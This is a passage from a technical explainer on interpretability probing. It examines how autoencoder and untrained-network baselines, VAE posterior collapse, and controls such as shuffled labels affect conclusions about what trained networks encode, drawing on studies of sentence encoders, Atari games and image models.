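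The method works the same way with an autoencoder's code as the baseline. A positive score still wouldn't show that the network contains information absent from the code. In the exclusive-or example, the conditional score for a linear probe is 1 bit, even though M adds only a product that anyone could compute from A.

### The probe family, the labels and the code

Since the gap depends on the probe family, researchers can report results for several families. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends plotting accuracy against probe complexity and comparing the curves. Enlarging the family never increases the remaining uncertainty for either representation, but it can increase or decrease the gap between them. In the exclusive-or example, the gap is zero for probes limited to a constant prediction, 1 bit for linear probes, and zero again for probes with two hidden units.

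The gap also depends on the number of labelled examples. The formal definition assumes the best probe in the family, but an experiment has to find one from limited data. Pimentel and Cotterell compared fastText vectors with fixed random vectors, one per word. Both identify the word, so they contain the same information about its part of speech. Probes did much worse on the random vectors, but with enough training data the results slowly approached those for fastText, most clearly in English. A gap measured with a thousand labels might therefore mostly disappear with a hundred thousand.

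Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include this effort in the score. They calculate how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the representations, including the bits needed to convey the probe or to learn it along the way. On part-of-speech tags, a probe was 97.8% accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer and 95.7% accurate on the same layer with random weights. Sending the labels took 192 kilobits with the trained layer and 294 with the random one, about 50% more, while accuracy differed by about two points.

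The gap depends as much on the autoencoder's code as on the probe. In the exclusive-or example, the autoencoder could have learned the code (a, Y) instead, since b is the exclusive-or of a and Y and the decoder can recover it exactly. That code is as short as (a, b) and also has zero reconstruction loss, but a linear probe can read Y from it, so the network's 1-bit advantage disappears. Reconstruction training doesn't favor either code, so which one an autoencoder learns may depend on its architecture and starting weights.

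The gap measures how much easier Y is to extract from the network's representation than from one particular autoencoder's code, for one family of probes. The translation study supports the claim that a logistic regression trained on 9,000 sentences could extract voice more easily from the translator's vectors than from those of the autoencoder Shi and colleagues trained.

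## Why can an autoencoder miss something that is plainly in its input?

A reconstruction loss adds up errors over the whole input, so a variable affects an autoencoder's training only as much as it changes that sum. In a sentence of 20 words, one wrong word adds noticeably to the loss, and the autoencoders in the translation studies made few such errors. In an image, a variable such as a ball's position may affect only a handful of pixels out of tens of thousands.

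### What a missing ball costs

Suppose the ball in *Pong* covers 8 of the frame's 33,600 pixels, or about 0.024%, with a brightness of 1 on a background of 0. A decoder that reproduces everything except the ball has a total squared error of 8. Making every pixel too bright by about 1.5% of the full range gives the same total, since 33,600 × 0.0154² ≈ 8.

Rough information about the ball's position hardly lowers the loss. Say the code narrows the position down to N equally likely places that don't overlap. Under squared error, the decoder does best by drawing a faint ball of brightness 1/N in each place, and the expected error is

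8N × (1/N)(1 − 1/N) = 8(1 − 1/N)

The frame has room for 4,200 such places. With no information about the ball, the error is 7.998. If the code contains one bit, recording whether the ball is in the left or right half of the screen, N falls to 2,100 and the error to 7.996. For a ball equally likely to be anywhere, that bit would raise a probe's R² for the horizontal coordinate from 0 to 0.75, yet it barely reduces the autoencoder's error. Even when only two places remain, the error is still 4. In this idealised case, gradient descent gets very little signal to begin encoding the position.

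### A code with room for one variable

An autoencoder can lose a variable even if it takes up a large part of the image. Suppose each input consists of two independent numbers, a nuisance n with variance 100 and the concept c with variance 1. A nuisance is variation unrelated to the concept, such as the lighting. A linear autoencoder compresses the two numbers to a single number, z = αn + βc.

Let p be the share of z's variance that comes from the nuisance. The best linear decoder recovers 100p of the nuisance's variance and 1 − p of the concept's, so a linear probe on z predicts the concept with R² = 1 − p. The reconstruction error is whatever variance the decoder doesn't recover:

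error = 101 − 100p − (1 − p) = 1 + 99R²

Any change that makes the concept easier to read from the code makes the reconstruction worse. Training therefore produces a code that copies the nuisance and accounts for 99% of the total variance, and a linear probe for the concept gets an R² of 0 on that code. A linear probe would get an R² of 1 on the raw input or on a code of two numbers.

The outcome also depends on the units. If we measured the concept in units one-twentieth the size, its variance would be 400, and the autoencoder would keep the concept and drop the nuisance, even though the inputs would contain the same information.

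### Twenty-two Atari games

The Atari benchmark of Anand and colleagues gives an idea of how much an autoencoder misses in practice. Its 2019 scores come from a small convolutional encoder, so they don't measure what current autoencoders can do.

Besides the VAE, the untrained encoder and the supervised upper bound, the benchmark includes three training methods. One predicts the pixels of the next frame. The other two are contrastive: they train the encoder to distinguish a later frame from unrelated frames by comparing representations, without generating pixels. Contrastive Predictive Coding (CPC) does this with whole frames. ST-DIM, which Anand and colleagues introduced, also compares small patches of consecutive frames.

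The scores below are F1 scores, calculated as they were for the parse trees but with classes in place of phrases. The frames come from an agent that chose its actions at random.

| Training of the encoder | Mean of 22 games | Small objects, all games | *Pong* | *Freeway* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No encoder (majority guess) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Untrained | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Reconstruct the frame (VAE) | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
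| Predict the next frame's pixels | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Contrastive (CPC) | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Contrastive (ST-DIM) | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Supervised | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

On average, the VAE did slightly worse than an encoder with random weights, but that result depends heavily on a few games. The VAE scored higher in eleven games and lower in nine, and *Freeway* alone accounts for more than half of the difference in the means. On frames from an agent that had learned to play, both encoders averaged 0.38.

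Anand and colleagues explain the low scores on small objects, such as balls and missiles, with the same argument as the arithmetic above: a method that models every pixel loses little by getting a few of them wrong. Small objects were hard for every method, including the supervised one, so a better test than the raw scores is how much of the gap between the majority guess and the supervised score each method closed. The VAE closed 29% of the gap for the position of the player's character but only 8% for small objects, while ST-DIM closed 67% and 71%. Small objects were therefore a particular weakness of the VAE, as the explanation predicts.

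In *Pong*, ST-DIM scored 0.72 more than the VAE and 0.71 more than the majority guess, so the VAE did no better than guessing. ST-DIM's lead over the VAE is therefore not strong evidence that contrastive training made the game's variables easier to read out. If an autoencoder's code has lost the variable, beating the autoencoder is no harder than beating chance, and the control adds nothing.

The ranking of the methods can also change from one variable to another within a game. In *Boxing*, two boxers move around a ring while a clock counts down:

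| Variable in *Boxing* | VAE | Next-frame pixels | CPC | ST-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Player's score | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Opponent's score | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Player, horizontal | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Player, vertical | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Opponent, horizontal | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Opponent, vertical | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.38 |

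CPC beat the VAE by 0.76 on the clock but lost to it on all four coordinates. Anand and colleagues point out that an encoder can tell frames apart almost perfectly by the clock, so it can succeed at contrastive training without learning anything else about the picture. The boxers fill many more pixels than the clock does, so they matter more for reconstruction. A researcher who used probes to compare CPC with this VAE could report a large win or a clear loss for CPC, depending on which variable they probed.

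A trained network can score below even a low baseline. Anand and colleagues also probed agents that had spent 50 million frames learning to play. The agents' representations averaged 0.27, below the VAE's 0.38 on frames collected in the same way, although the researchers call this result preliminary.

### How a VAE's penalty can empty its code

On *Freeway*, the VAE scored 0.01, the same as the majority guess, while the encoder that predicted the next frame's pixels scored 0.81. Object size doesn't explain the VAE's low score, because most of the labelled variables are the positions of cars, which the benchmark doesn't class as small objects. One possible cause is the penalty that distinguishes a VAE from a plain autoencoder.

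Leaving out a constant, a VAE's loss for one input is

loss = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² / 2s² + Σⱼ ½(μⱼ² + σⱼ² − ln σⱼ² − 1)

The first sum runs over the pixels. The number s² is the variance of the noise that the model assumes in each pixel, so a larger s² makes reconstruction errors count for less. The second sum, the penalty, runs over the code units, where μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation that the encoder outputs. The penalty is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. If the encoder outputs those values for every input, the decoder receives pure noise. Researchers call this *posterior collapse*. *λ-VAE* (2026), which tries to prevent it, notes that a fully collapsed code is statistically independent of the input, so no probe can recover a variable from it.

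We can calculate when encoding the ball in *Pong* would lower a VAE's loss. *Forget-me-not! Contrastive Critics for Mitigating Posterior Collapse* (2022) splits the average penalty into two parts, one of which is the mutual information between the input and the code. The other part can't be negative, so the penalty is at least as large as the mutual information. Identifying one of 4,200 places takes ln 4,200, or about 8.3, units of information, and encoding the ball reduces the reconstruction term by 8/(2s²). With s = 1, the reduction is 4, which is less than the penalty, so the loss is lower if the code omits the ball. With s = 0.1, the reduction is 400, far more than the penalty, so the loss is lower if the code includes the ball. Averaging the squared error over the pixels instead of adding it up divides the reduction by 33,600, so omitting the ball again gives the lower loss unless the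 penalty is scaled down too.

A VAE can therefore lose a variable even if the code has room for it. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker et al., 2019) shows that a linear VAE performs a probabilistic form of principal component analysis, which can't capture a component if s² is larger than that component's variance. In the two-variable example, setting s² = 4 would remove the concept (variance 1) and keep the nuisance (variance 100), however many units the code had.

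Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to nonlinear VAEs in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*. They derive an approximate rule that the entire code collapses once s² exceeds the data's variance along its first principal component. Experiments on artificial data and standard image datasets agreed with the rule. On the artificial data, where the threshold was 1, the penalty fell to zero as s² reached 1 and stayed at zero above that.

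The penalty is not the only cause of collapse. Lucas and colleagues show that the linear model collapses in the same way when trained on the exact likelihood of the data, without the VAE's approximation. They recommend letting the model learn s² during training. A common alternative is to start with a small penalty and gradually raise it to full strength, but they found that the code typically collapsed again once normal training resumed.

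The decoder can also be too capable. *Forget-me-not!* explains that if the decoder can model the data well without the code, the VAE gains nothing by incurring the penalty. According to *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs* (2019), collapse is especially common with text, where a decoder can often guess the next word from the earlier ones.

A collapsed code would produce exactly the VAE's score in *Freeway*, but Anand and colleagues don't report the size of the penalty, which would show whether the code collapsed. A plain autoencoder doesn't have this penalty, so its code can't collapse in this way.

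### Photographs

In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) argue that photographs resemble the two-variable example because most of their pixel variance is in features that do little to identify the object. To test this, they made two filtered versions of every image in Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs labeled by object. One version kept only the top principal components, which account for 90% of the pixel variance, and the other kept only the bottom ones, which account for 20% (the two sets overlap). A classifier trained on the first version reached 45% accuracy on test images, while one trained on the second reached 55%.

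This experiment measures what a network can learn from each part of an image, which isn't the same as what a linear probe can read from an autoencoder's code. Balestriero and LeCun connect the two by tracking deep autoencoders during training. The reconstructions became accurate along the top components first and the bottom ones much later. An autoencoder may therefore produce convincing pictures long before its code includes the details that identify objects, and a baseline's result may depend on when training stopped.

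They also analyse a linear encoder that trains on two losses at once, the error in predicting the labels plus λ times the reconstruction error. As λ grows, the solution approaches ordinary principal component analysis. In the two-variable example, with the concept as the label, the combined loss is

(1 − R²) + λ(1 + 99R²)

The code represents the concept instead of the nuisance only when λ is below 1/99, so label errors have to count more than 99 times as much as reconstruction errors.

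An autoencoder with a large enough code can keep some information about its input without discarding the rest. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten classes of photographs, and also trained one autoencoder in each pair to classify the image from its code. For the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. Reconstruction quality is therefore a poor measure of how readable a code is.

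Ghandikota's senior thesis at Brown University, *The 'Ill-Posed' Reconstruction Gap of Masked Autoencoders*, reports a similar spread in 586 training runs. Among models with nearly the same reconstruction error, the accuracy of linear probes varied by 55 to 65 percentage points. Many of the runs included a label signal that pushed the encoder towards or away from the classes, so the spread probably overstates the variation in ordinary training.

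Balestriero and LeCun's argument applies less to images without a background. For these, they found that reconstruction and classification required largely the same components, even with a code only 20% as long as the input. The overlap shrank with more complex backgrounds, higher resolution and finer distinctions between classes.

### Where reconstruction does well

Most of the evidence that reconstruction can produce readable representations comes from masked autoencoders. During training, a masked autoencoder receives an image with most of its patches hidden, often 75%, and learns to fill them in. This is harder than copying because it must infer the missing patches from the visible ones. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, in the linear case, adding Gaussian noise to the input does not change how well the code supports classification, while masking can improve it. They put the effect of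 masking on ImageNet accuracy at roughly 50% to 74%.

*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that Balestriero co-wrote, compares reconstruction with joint embedding, which trains an encoder, without a decoder, to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same image. Its analysis of linear models favours reconstruction when the irrelevant variation in the data is weak and joint embedding when it is strong. Both methods can fail to discard irrelevant variation, even with unlimited data, if the alterations used in training don't resemble it. Supervised training doesn't have this limitation, because with enough labelled examples the model learns which variation is irrelevant.

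They also tested trained image networks on increasingly corrupted photographs. From the mildest to the most severe corruption, linear probe accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for a masked autoencoder, compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, which are both joint-embedding encoders. This fits the theory, although BYOL used a different architecture from the other two, so the training method isn't the only difference.

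The strongest result in favour of reconstruction comes from *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* by Yang, Li and colleagues (2025). They trained Pixio, a masked autoencoder, on 2 billion web images and compared it with DINOv3, a leading joint-embedding encoder. With both encoders frozen, they trained a linear model to predict the distance to each point in photographs of indoor scenes. The root-mean-square error was 0.366 for Pixio and 0.559 for DINOv3, even though Pixio's encoder had about 25% fewer parameters.

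Pixio did worse than DINOv3 when a linear probe was used to identify the object in an ImageNet photograph. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because DINOv3's training data included ImageNet images many times over, while Pixio's didn't deliberately include any. Still, the pattern fits the pixel argument. Depth affects the size, shading and sharpness of nearly everything in a picture, so a network needs it to fill in missing pixels. The difference between two breeds of dog may affect only a few details, so it matters less for that task.

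Pixio also shows how much an autoencoder's scores depend on its design. Yang and colleagues found that the most useful representations in the original masked autoencoder came well before the encoder's last layer, and they suspect that the final layers were doing part of the decoder's work. To test this, they deepened the decoder from 8 blocks to 32 and left the encoder's architecture unchanged. A nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 35.3% to 55.8%. In a separate test with the original decoder, accuracy rose by 19 points when they hid larger blocks of the image, so that the network couldn't fill gaps by copying from adjacent patches. Changing the decoder, which the researcher discards before probing, could therefore shift an autoencoder baseline's score by about 20 points.

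## How does the verdict change with a different baseline?

A trained network that beats an autoencoder can tie with or lose to a different baseline on the same concept with the same probe. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues provide the clearest evidence in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (2018). They trained translators and autoencoders with the same architectures, kept untrained copies, and probed all of them for ten properties of English sentences.

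### Ten sentence properties, two baselines

Two of their architectures are the most useful to compare. One is a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions and produces a vector for every word. *Max pooling* then reduces these vectors to one by keeping each unit's largest value across the words. The other is a gated convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words through eight layers and ends with the same pooling.

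For each architecture, the researchers trained one network to translate English into French and another to reproduce the English, using about 2 million sentences from the European Parliament. A third network kept its random starting weights. All the networks used the same fastText word vectors, which stayed fixed during training.

The probes were trained on 100,000 sentences from books and tested on 10,000 others. Every class had the same number of sentences, so guessing gives 50% accuracy on tense. The probes were small MLPs, except for word content, where logistic regression worked better.

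The table gives the French translator's accuracy minus each baseline's, in percentage points. For word content, the probe has to identify which of 1,000 words the sentence contains. For the swapped, replaced and reversed tasks, it has to determine whether the researchers have altered the sentence.

| Property | LSTM: lead over autoencoder | LSTM: lead over untrained | Convolutional: lead over autoencoder | Convolutional: lead over untrained |
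|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | −19.0 | +6.8 | −14.6 | −5.5 |
| Word content | +40.8 | −30.5 | +24.5 | +24.2 |
| Depth of parse tree | +6.2 | +5.5 | −1.7 | +14.3 |
| Top-level structure | +7.0 | +10.1 | +2.4 | +30.1 |
| Swapped neighbouring words | +1.8 | +3.1 | −4.0 | +5.9 |
| Tense of main verb | +3.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +9.7 |
| Number of subject | +3.3 | +4.5 | +0.3 | +16.6 |
| Number of object | +5.6 | +7.2 | +0.1 | +15.7 |
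| Replaced word | −0.2 | −0.1 | −7.4 | +4.7 |
| Reversed clauses | +3.7 | +7.1 | −0.4 | +12.4 |

On tense, the LSTM translator scored 89.5%, the autoencoder 86.4% and the untrained network 89.2%. With the convolutional architecture, the scores were 87.9%, 87.7% and 78.2%. The LSTM translator therefore beat the autoencoder and tied with the untrained network, while the convolutional translator tied with the autoencoder and beat the untrained network. With 10,000 test sentences, the standard error of these gaps is at most about 0.6 points, so the choice of test sentences could explain the gaps of 0.2 and 0.3 points but not the larger ones.

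The tie with the convolutional autoencoder may be a peculiarity of one training run. German and Finnish translators with the convolutional architecture both scored 90.4% on tense, 2.7 points above the autoencoder, and the French one did worse than the German one on all ten properties. The change in which baseline is harder to beat doesn't depend on the translator, because it involves only the scores of the autoencoder and the untrained network.

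Switching between the LSTM and the convolutional network changed the autoencoder's accuracy by at most 3 points on any property, but changed the untrained network's by 9 to 72 points, depending on the property. Training for reconstruction seems to have made the two architectures nearly equivalent for these probes. Their shared max pooling probably helped, because an autoencoder that used an LSTM's final states instead scored about 10 points lower on tree depth.

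### Word content and sentence length

The verdict reverses most sharply for word content in the LSTM. The translator scored 58.3%, compared with 17.5% for the autoencoder and 88.8% for the untrained network. Learning to translate therefore appears to make words easier to identify if the autoencoder is the only baseline, but harder if the untrained network is.

Both statements are correct. A simple average of the input word vectors gets 91.6%, so the words are easy to identify before the network processes them, and an LSTM with random weights mostly preserves that. Training to translate made the words much harder to identify, but accuracy rose from one epoch to the next, so most of the drop must have happened within the first epoch. Training to copy the input made the words even harder to identify.

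A probe can hardly identify a sentence's words from the autoencoder's code, which is odd because the autoencoder was trained to output those words. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the code stores the words in a complex form from which their probe can't easily extract them. Or the code may lack some of the words, since the autoencoder was trained on parliamentary speeches and the probe's sentences came from books. The autoencoder's reconstruction accuracy on the book sentences would help decide between these explanations, but the paper's results for the training tasks don't include the autoencoder.

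The autoencoder does best on sentence length. Its decoder has to stop copying at the right place, so its code needs to represent the sentence's length, and a probe assigned 99.1% of sentences to the correct one of six length ranges. The LSTM translator scored 80.1%, below the autoencoder but above the untrained network's 73.3%. Length also became harder to recover from the translator as its training continued, so the gap with the autoencoder depends on when the researchers stopped training.

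### Why were the 2016 autoencoders no better than guessing on tense?

The 2018 autoencoders scored 86.4% and 87.7% on tense, far above the 50% expected from guessing. In the 2016 translation study, Shi and colleagues' autoencoders did no better on tense than a constant guess. Several differences between the experiments could explain why the results differ.

Class balance is one factor, since a weak signal may not raise accuracy when one class is common. A signal as strong as the one from 2018 probably would, though. Suppose the probe's evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one per tense, far enough apart for 80% accuracy on balanced classes. If 80% of the sentences were in one tense, the best use of the same evidence would give about 86% accuracy, 6 points above always guessing that tense.

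The type of probe explains little of the difference from the 2016 results. Conneau and colleagues repeated their tests with logistic regression, the kind of probe used in 2016, and the autoencoders still scored between 80.0% and 85.7% on tense. The number of training examples may matter more, because the 2016 probes were trained on far fewer.

Overlap between training and test sentences should have had the opposite effect. Conneau and colleagues kept each main verb form in only one of the two sets, so a probe couldn't succeed by remembering that "walked" is past tense. They say it is unclear whether the 2016 study did the same. If it didn't, its test was easier than theirs.

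The most likely explanation is the pretrained word vectors. Averaging the fastText vectors of a sentence, without any encoder, gives 89.1% on tense. The average works because the verbs in an English sentence usually share a tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb has the same tense as most of the other verbs. Tense is therefore already readable in the input to an autoencoder that uses these vectors, and the encoder only has to preserve it.

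If the 2016 networks learned their word vectors from scratch, as translation models of the time usually did, their autoencoders lacked the advantage of pretrained vectors. Copying requires a network to distinguish "walked" from "walks", but not to represent what "walked" and "jumped" have in common. Retraining the 2018 autoencoders with random word vectors would test this explanation.

The LSTM translator scored 89.5% on tense, only 0.4 points above the plain average of the fastText word vectors, so nearly all of its readable tense information could have come from fastText. The gap was larger for the number of the object, where the translator scored 89.1% and the average 79.8%.

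### Which untrained encoder?

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, tested how well sentence encoders perform without training. They built three kinds of encoder on top of pretrained word vectors. The simplest multiplies every word vector by the same random matrix and pools the results. The second is an LSTM with random weights. The third is an *echo state network*, a recurrent network whose random weights are small enough that the influence of earlier words fades.

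They compared the random encoders with two trained encoders on the ten properties from 2018. InferSent had learned from labelled sentence pairs to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts the other, and SkipThought had learned to predict the sentences before and after a given one. On tense, the random encoders scored between 86.3% and 86.6%, InferSent scored 86.8%, and SkipThought scored 90.2%.

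The verdict for InferSent depends on which random encoder is the baseline. InferSent scored 57.3% when the probe had to detect swapped words. The random LSTM, which has InferSent's basic architecture, scored 55.2%, but the echo state network scored 62.9%. Training therefore seems to have helped InferSent slightly, but an untrained network with a different architecture did better. Wieting and Kiela suspect that the echo state network had an advantage because they could tune more of its settings.

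The length of a baseline's vectors also affects its score. A plain average of word vectors has 300 numbers and scored 83.7% on tense and 87.5% on word content. The random-matrix encoder, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, scored 86.3% and 97.1%. Its only information about the sentence came from the same word vectors, but it gave the probe more numbers to combine. Wieting and Kiela recommend a random baseline with vectors as long as the studied encoder's.

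Wieting and Kiela's results also cast doubt on one of the 2018 scores. Conneau and colleagues' untrained LSTM reached 73.3% on the replaced-word task, which they attributed to the architecture. Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM got 49.7% on that task, no better than guessing, and neither of their trained encoders exceeded 54.5%. They warn that details such as padding (the filler that makes sentences in a batch equally long) and sorting can accidentally favour some methods. This might explain the 73.3%, although neither paper tests it.

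With guessing as the baseline, the LSTM translator gains 23 points on replaced words. The untrained copy went through the same procedure and scored 0.1 points higher than the translator. This rules out translation training as the source of the 23 points, even if nobody knows the actual cause.

In Zhang and Bowman's comparison of training tasks, the untrained encoder was slightly harder to beat than the autoencoder. The 2018 scores suggest that this depends on the architecture. With a linear probe for tense, the untrained network scored 3.0 points higher than the autoencoder in the max-pooled LSTM and 3.7 points higher in the LSTM that used final states, but 7.2 points lower in the convolutional network. In the Atari benchmark, which of the two baselines scored higher varied from game to game.

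### What each control tests

Shuffled labels and control tasks test the probe. For the shuffled-label control, researchers randomly reassign the training labels and retrain the probe. It should then score at chance on held-out data, and a clearly higher score would point to a fault in the experiment. A well-run probe passes easily because random labels give it no pattern that could carry over to new examples.

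*Control tasks*, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, are stricter because a probe can solve them by memorising. The researchers give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always belong to class 7. They then subtract the probe's accuracy on this task from its accuracy on the real one to get its *selectivity*. Braun explains in *Excess Separability* (2026) that the method addresses the problem that accuracy mixes what the representation encodes with what the probe can learn. A probe with high accuracy and low selectivity might have learned the concept word by word from the training labels.

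A surface-feature baseline tests whether the labels can be predicted from simple properties of the text. They can if a classifier that sees only word counts or sentence lengths does nearly as well as the probe. In the 2018 study, a classifier using only word counts reached 77.7% accuracy on tense, even though no main verb form appeared in both the training and test sets, because the other verbs in a sentence often reveal the tense.

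Braun describes a more serious case from research on whether a language model was trained on a benchmark's questions. Researchers train a probe to distinguish texts in the model's training data from texts that weren't. In several widely used datasets, the two groups come from different periods and differ in topic and style, so a classifier can tell them apart without using the language model.

The untrained encoder tests how much the architecture and any pretrained vectors it receives contribute to the result. It goes through the same pooling, padding and probing as the trained network and differs only in its weights. If the trained network outperforms it, training made a difference, but the comparison doesn't show which feature of training was responsible, since almost any objective might have produced the same improvement.

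Comparing a network with an autoencoder tests the effect of the training objective. In the 2018 study, the translator and the autoencoder read the same kind of text and had the same architecture and word vectors, but they were trained to output different sentences. Among the convolutional networks, the French translator scored 16.6 points higher than its untrained copy on the number of the subject, but only 0.3 points higher than the autoencoder, so learning to copy English was enough to produce nearly all of the improvement.

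A third trained network can serve as the baseline for comparing two specific training objectives. The LSTM that Conneau and colleagues trained on the same kind of sentence-pair judgments as InferSent scored 86.7% on tense and 87.3% on word content. The translator scored 2.8 points higher on tense and 29.0 points lower on word content. Changing the target language made much less difference, and the three LSTM translators scored within a point of each other on tense.

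Such a comparison can be unfair if the other network's training resembles the probing task. The LSTM trained to output parse trees scored 90.9% on tense, but it learned from the same automatic parser that supplied the probe's labels. Conneau and colleagues checked 200 sentences by hand and found that the parser's tense labels were right only 85% of the time. They conclude that the network's high scores probably reflect how the parser assigns labels, including its mistakes.

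A study that uses several controls still needs to measure their uncertainty. Braun subtracted an estimated baseline to correct for differences between two sets of texts, then repeated the estimate with different random splits of the data. The baseline's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the random variation the result had to exceed. Including this uncertainty raised the p-value of the study's one apparently significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Neural baselines can have the same problem because their scores vary with the random starting weights.

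### Controls in studies from 2026

Recent studies still rely mainly on controls for the probe and the data. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) examined three world models, networks that learn how a scene changes in response to actions. They trained MLP probes to recover positions and velocities in simulations of a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a two-jointed arm.

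Their control is a probe with the same architecture that receives the true physical state but trains on shuffled targets. The researchers report every other error as a percentage of this probe's error on the real targets. For most combinations of model, task and input, position errors were 0% to 7% and velocity errors were 3% to 22%. When two of the models received only one video frame at a time, their velocity errors on the cart task rose to about 130%, as expected, since a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

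An error of 5% means the probe is 20 times as accurate as the control, but it doesn't show whether training made the position easier to read. An untrained network might do nearly as well, since the position is visible in the picture. This doesn't undermine the paper's main argument, which is about what the models fail to capture. Their poor recovery of velocity is a weakness regardless of how well an untrained network does.

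The study allows a rough comparison with reconstruction because one of its models, DreamerV3, learns partly by reconstructing its input, while TD-MPC2 and LeWM (the model from *LeWorldModel*) do not. With video input on the cart task, velocity errors were 9.5% for DreamerV3, 10.2% for LeWM and 11.5% for TD-MPC2. The models also differ in architecture, training data and vector length (192 to 1,536 numbers), so these figures can't isolate the effect of reconstruction as a matched autoencoder would.

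In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) used a broader set of controls for language models. They trained linear probes on five models to detect facts that matter when people assign blame, such as whether someone acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent the harm. Accuracy for both of these facts approached 90% in the three larger models.

Probes with shuffled labels stayed near chance, and the real probes generally did better than probes on a random 64-dimensional projection. The real probes also outperformed the lexical control, a classifier that used only weighted word counts from each scenario, across most layers in the three larger models (4 to 8 billion parameters). Yu and colleagues don't claim this for the two smaller models, so word choice may explain much of what the probes detected there.

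They also adapted the shuffled-label control to test whether the models use this information. They shifted a model's activations along the direction a probe had learned and checked whether the model's judgments of responsibility and blame changed as psychological theory predicts. To pass, a concept's direction had to have a larger effect than both a random direction and a direction learned from shuffled labels. Intention and obligation passed in all five models at both 60% and 80% of the way through the layers.

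### Pretrained, random and reconstruction-trained layers

*Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) compares trained encoders with both random and reconstruction-trained ones. However, it measures how much of a layer's own input a decoder can rebuild from the layer's output, rather than whether the layer encodes a concept.

A convolutional layer applies its weights to one small patch of its input at a time. For each layer, the researchers took one patch from each of 48,000 images and computed the layer's output for it. They fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch from the output, using 40,000 of the patches, and calculated R² on the other 8,000. They repeated this with random weights in the layer, and again with weights trained together with the decoder to reconstruct the patch. In that last version, the layer and decoder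 are in effect a one-layer autoencoder.

The researchers tested 13 trained image classifiers. Averaged over layers, random weights had a higher R² than the trained weights in 10 of the 13. The difference, trained minus random, ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a version of ResNet18. Three of the ten negative differences were smaller than 0.01 in magnitude, which the researchers consider too small to interpret. Weights trained for reconstruction scored higher than both the classifier weights and the random weights in nearly every layer.

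A layer's input was often slightly harder to reconstruct in a network trained to classify images than in one with random weights. If a trained classifier beats an autoencoder on a concept, it is probably not because its layers preserve more of their input. The classifier could preserve less and still do better, since discarding irrelevant detail can make a concept easier to read.

Reconstruction scores have the same bias towards high-variance features as the autoencoder's loss. Spiridonov and colleagues calculated the exact mutual information between input and output in a simplified model of four ResNet18 layers, with a fixed amount of noise in the output. In one layer, the trained weights preserved 206 bits and random weights 261. In two others, the trained weights also preserved less information than random weights, but they gave better reconstructions at low noise because they kept more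 of the highest-variance features.

The researchers also built hybrid baselines, which keep one property of the trained weights and randomise the rest. A layer's weight matrix can stretch its input by different amounts in different directions. Copying the trained directions onto random weights made the input easier to reconstruct in 11 of the 13 networks. Copying either the amounts of stretching or how often each unit is active made it harder in all 13.

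These effects can cancel out. In ResNet50, the trained and random weights differed by only 0.003 in average R². Copying the directions alone raised R² by 0.035, while copying the amounts of stretching lowered it by 0.021 and copying the activity rates by 0.022. Training had changed the layers in ways that affected reconstruction, even though average R² was almost the same as with ordinary random weights.

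## What does it show when the network beats the autoencoder?

If the comparison is fair, the network's better result suggests only that its training made the concept easier for that kind of probe to decode than training for reconstruction did. The comparison is fair only if the inputs, capacity and probing were equal and the autoencoder's code retained the concept, which some image autoencoders' codes don't.

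If the network scores higher than the autoencoder, then just any compact encoding of the input would not have produced the network's score. The higher score doesn't show that the representation is organised around the concept or that the network uses the concept, although researchers often want to conclude one or the other. Each of those claims needs its own measurement.

### Random layers can make a concept readable

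A layer can make a concept linearly readable without any training. In the exclusive-or example, a linear probe obtains no usable information from the code (a, b). Suppose a network passes both bits through and adds one unit with arbitrary weights:

u = max(0, 0.8a + 0.5b − 0.6)

On the four possible inputs, u equals 0.2a + 0.5ab. The weighted sum 1.8a + b − 4u therefore equals the exclusive-or of a and b, and the network beats the code by a full bit. Almost any random unit that is active for some of the four inputs and inactive for others would also work.

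Kutluozen and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let ψ(x; ω) be the output of a unit with random weights ω. They consider targets that can be written as an average over all possible units, each multiplied by a coefficient β(ω):

y(x) = E[β(ω) ψ(x; ω)]

For common types of random unit, these targets include a wide range of smooth functions of the input. A layer of d random units is a sample from all possible units, so a weighted sum over the layer estimates the average, much as a poll estimates the opinion of a population:

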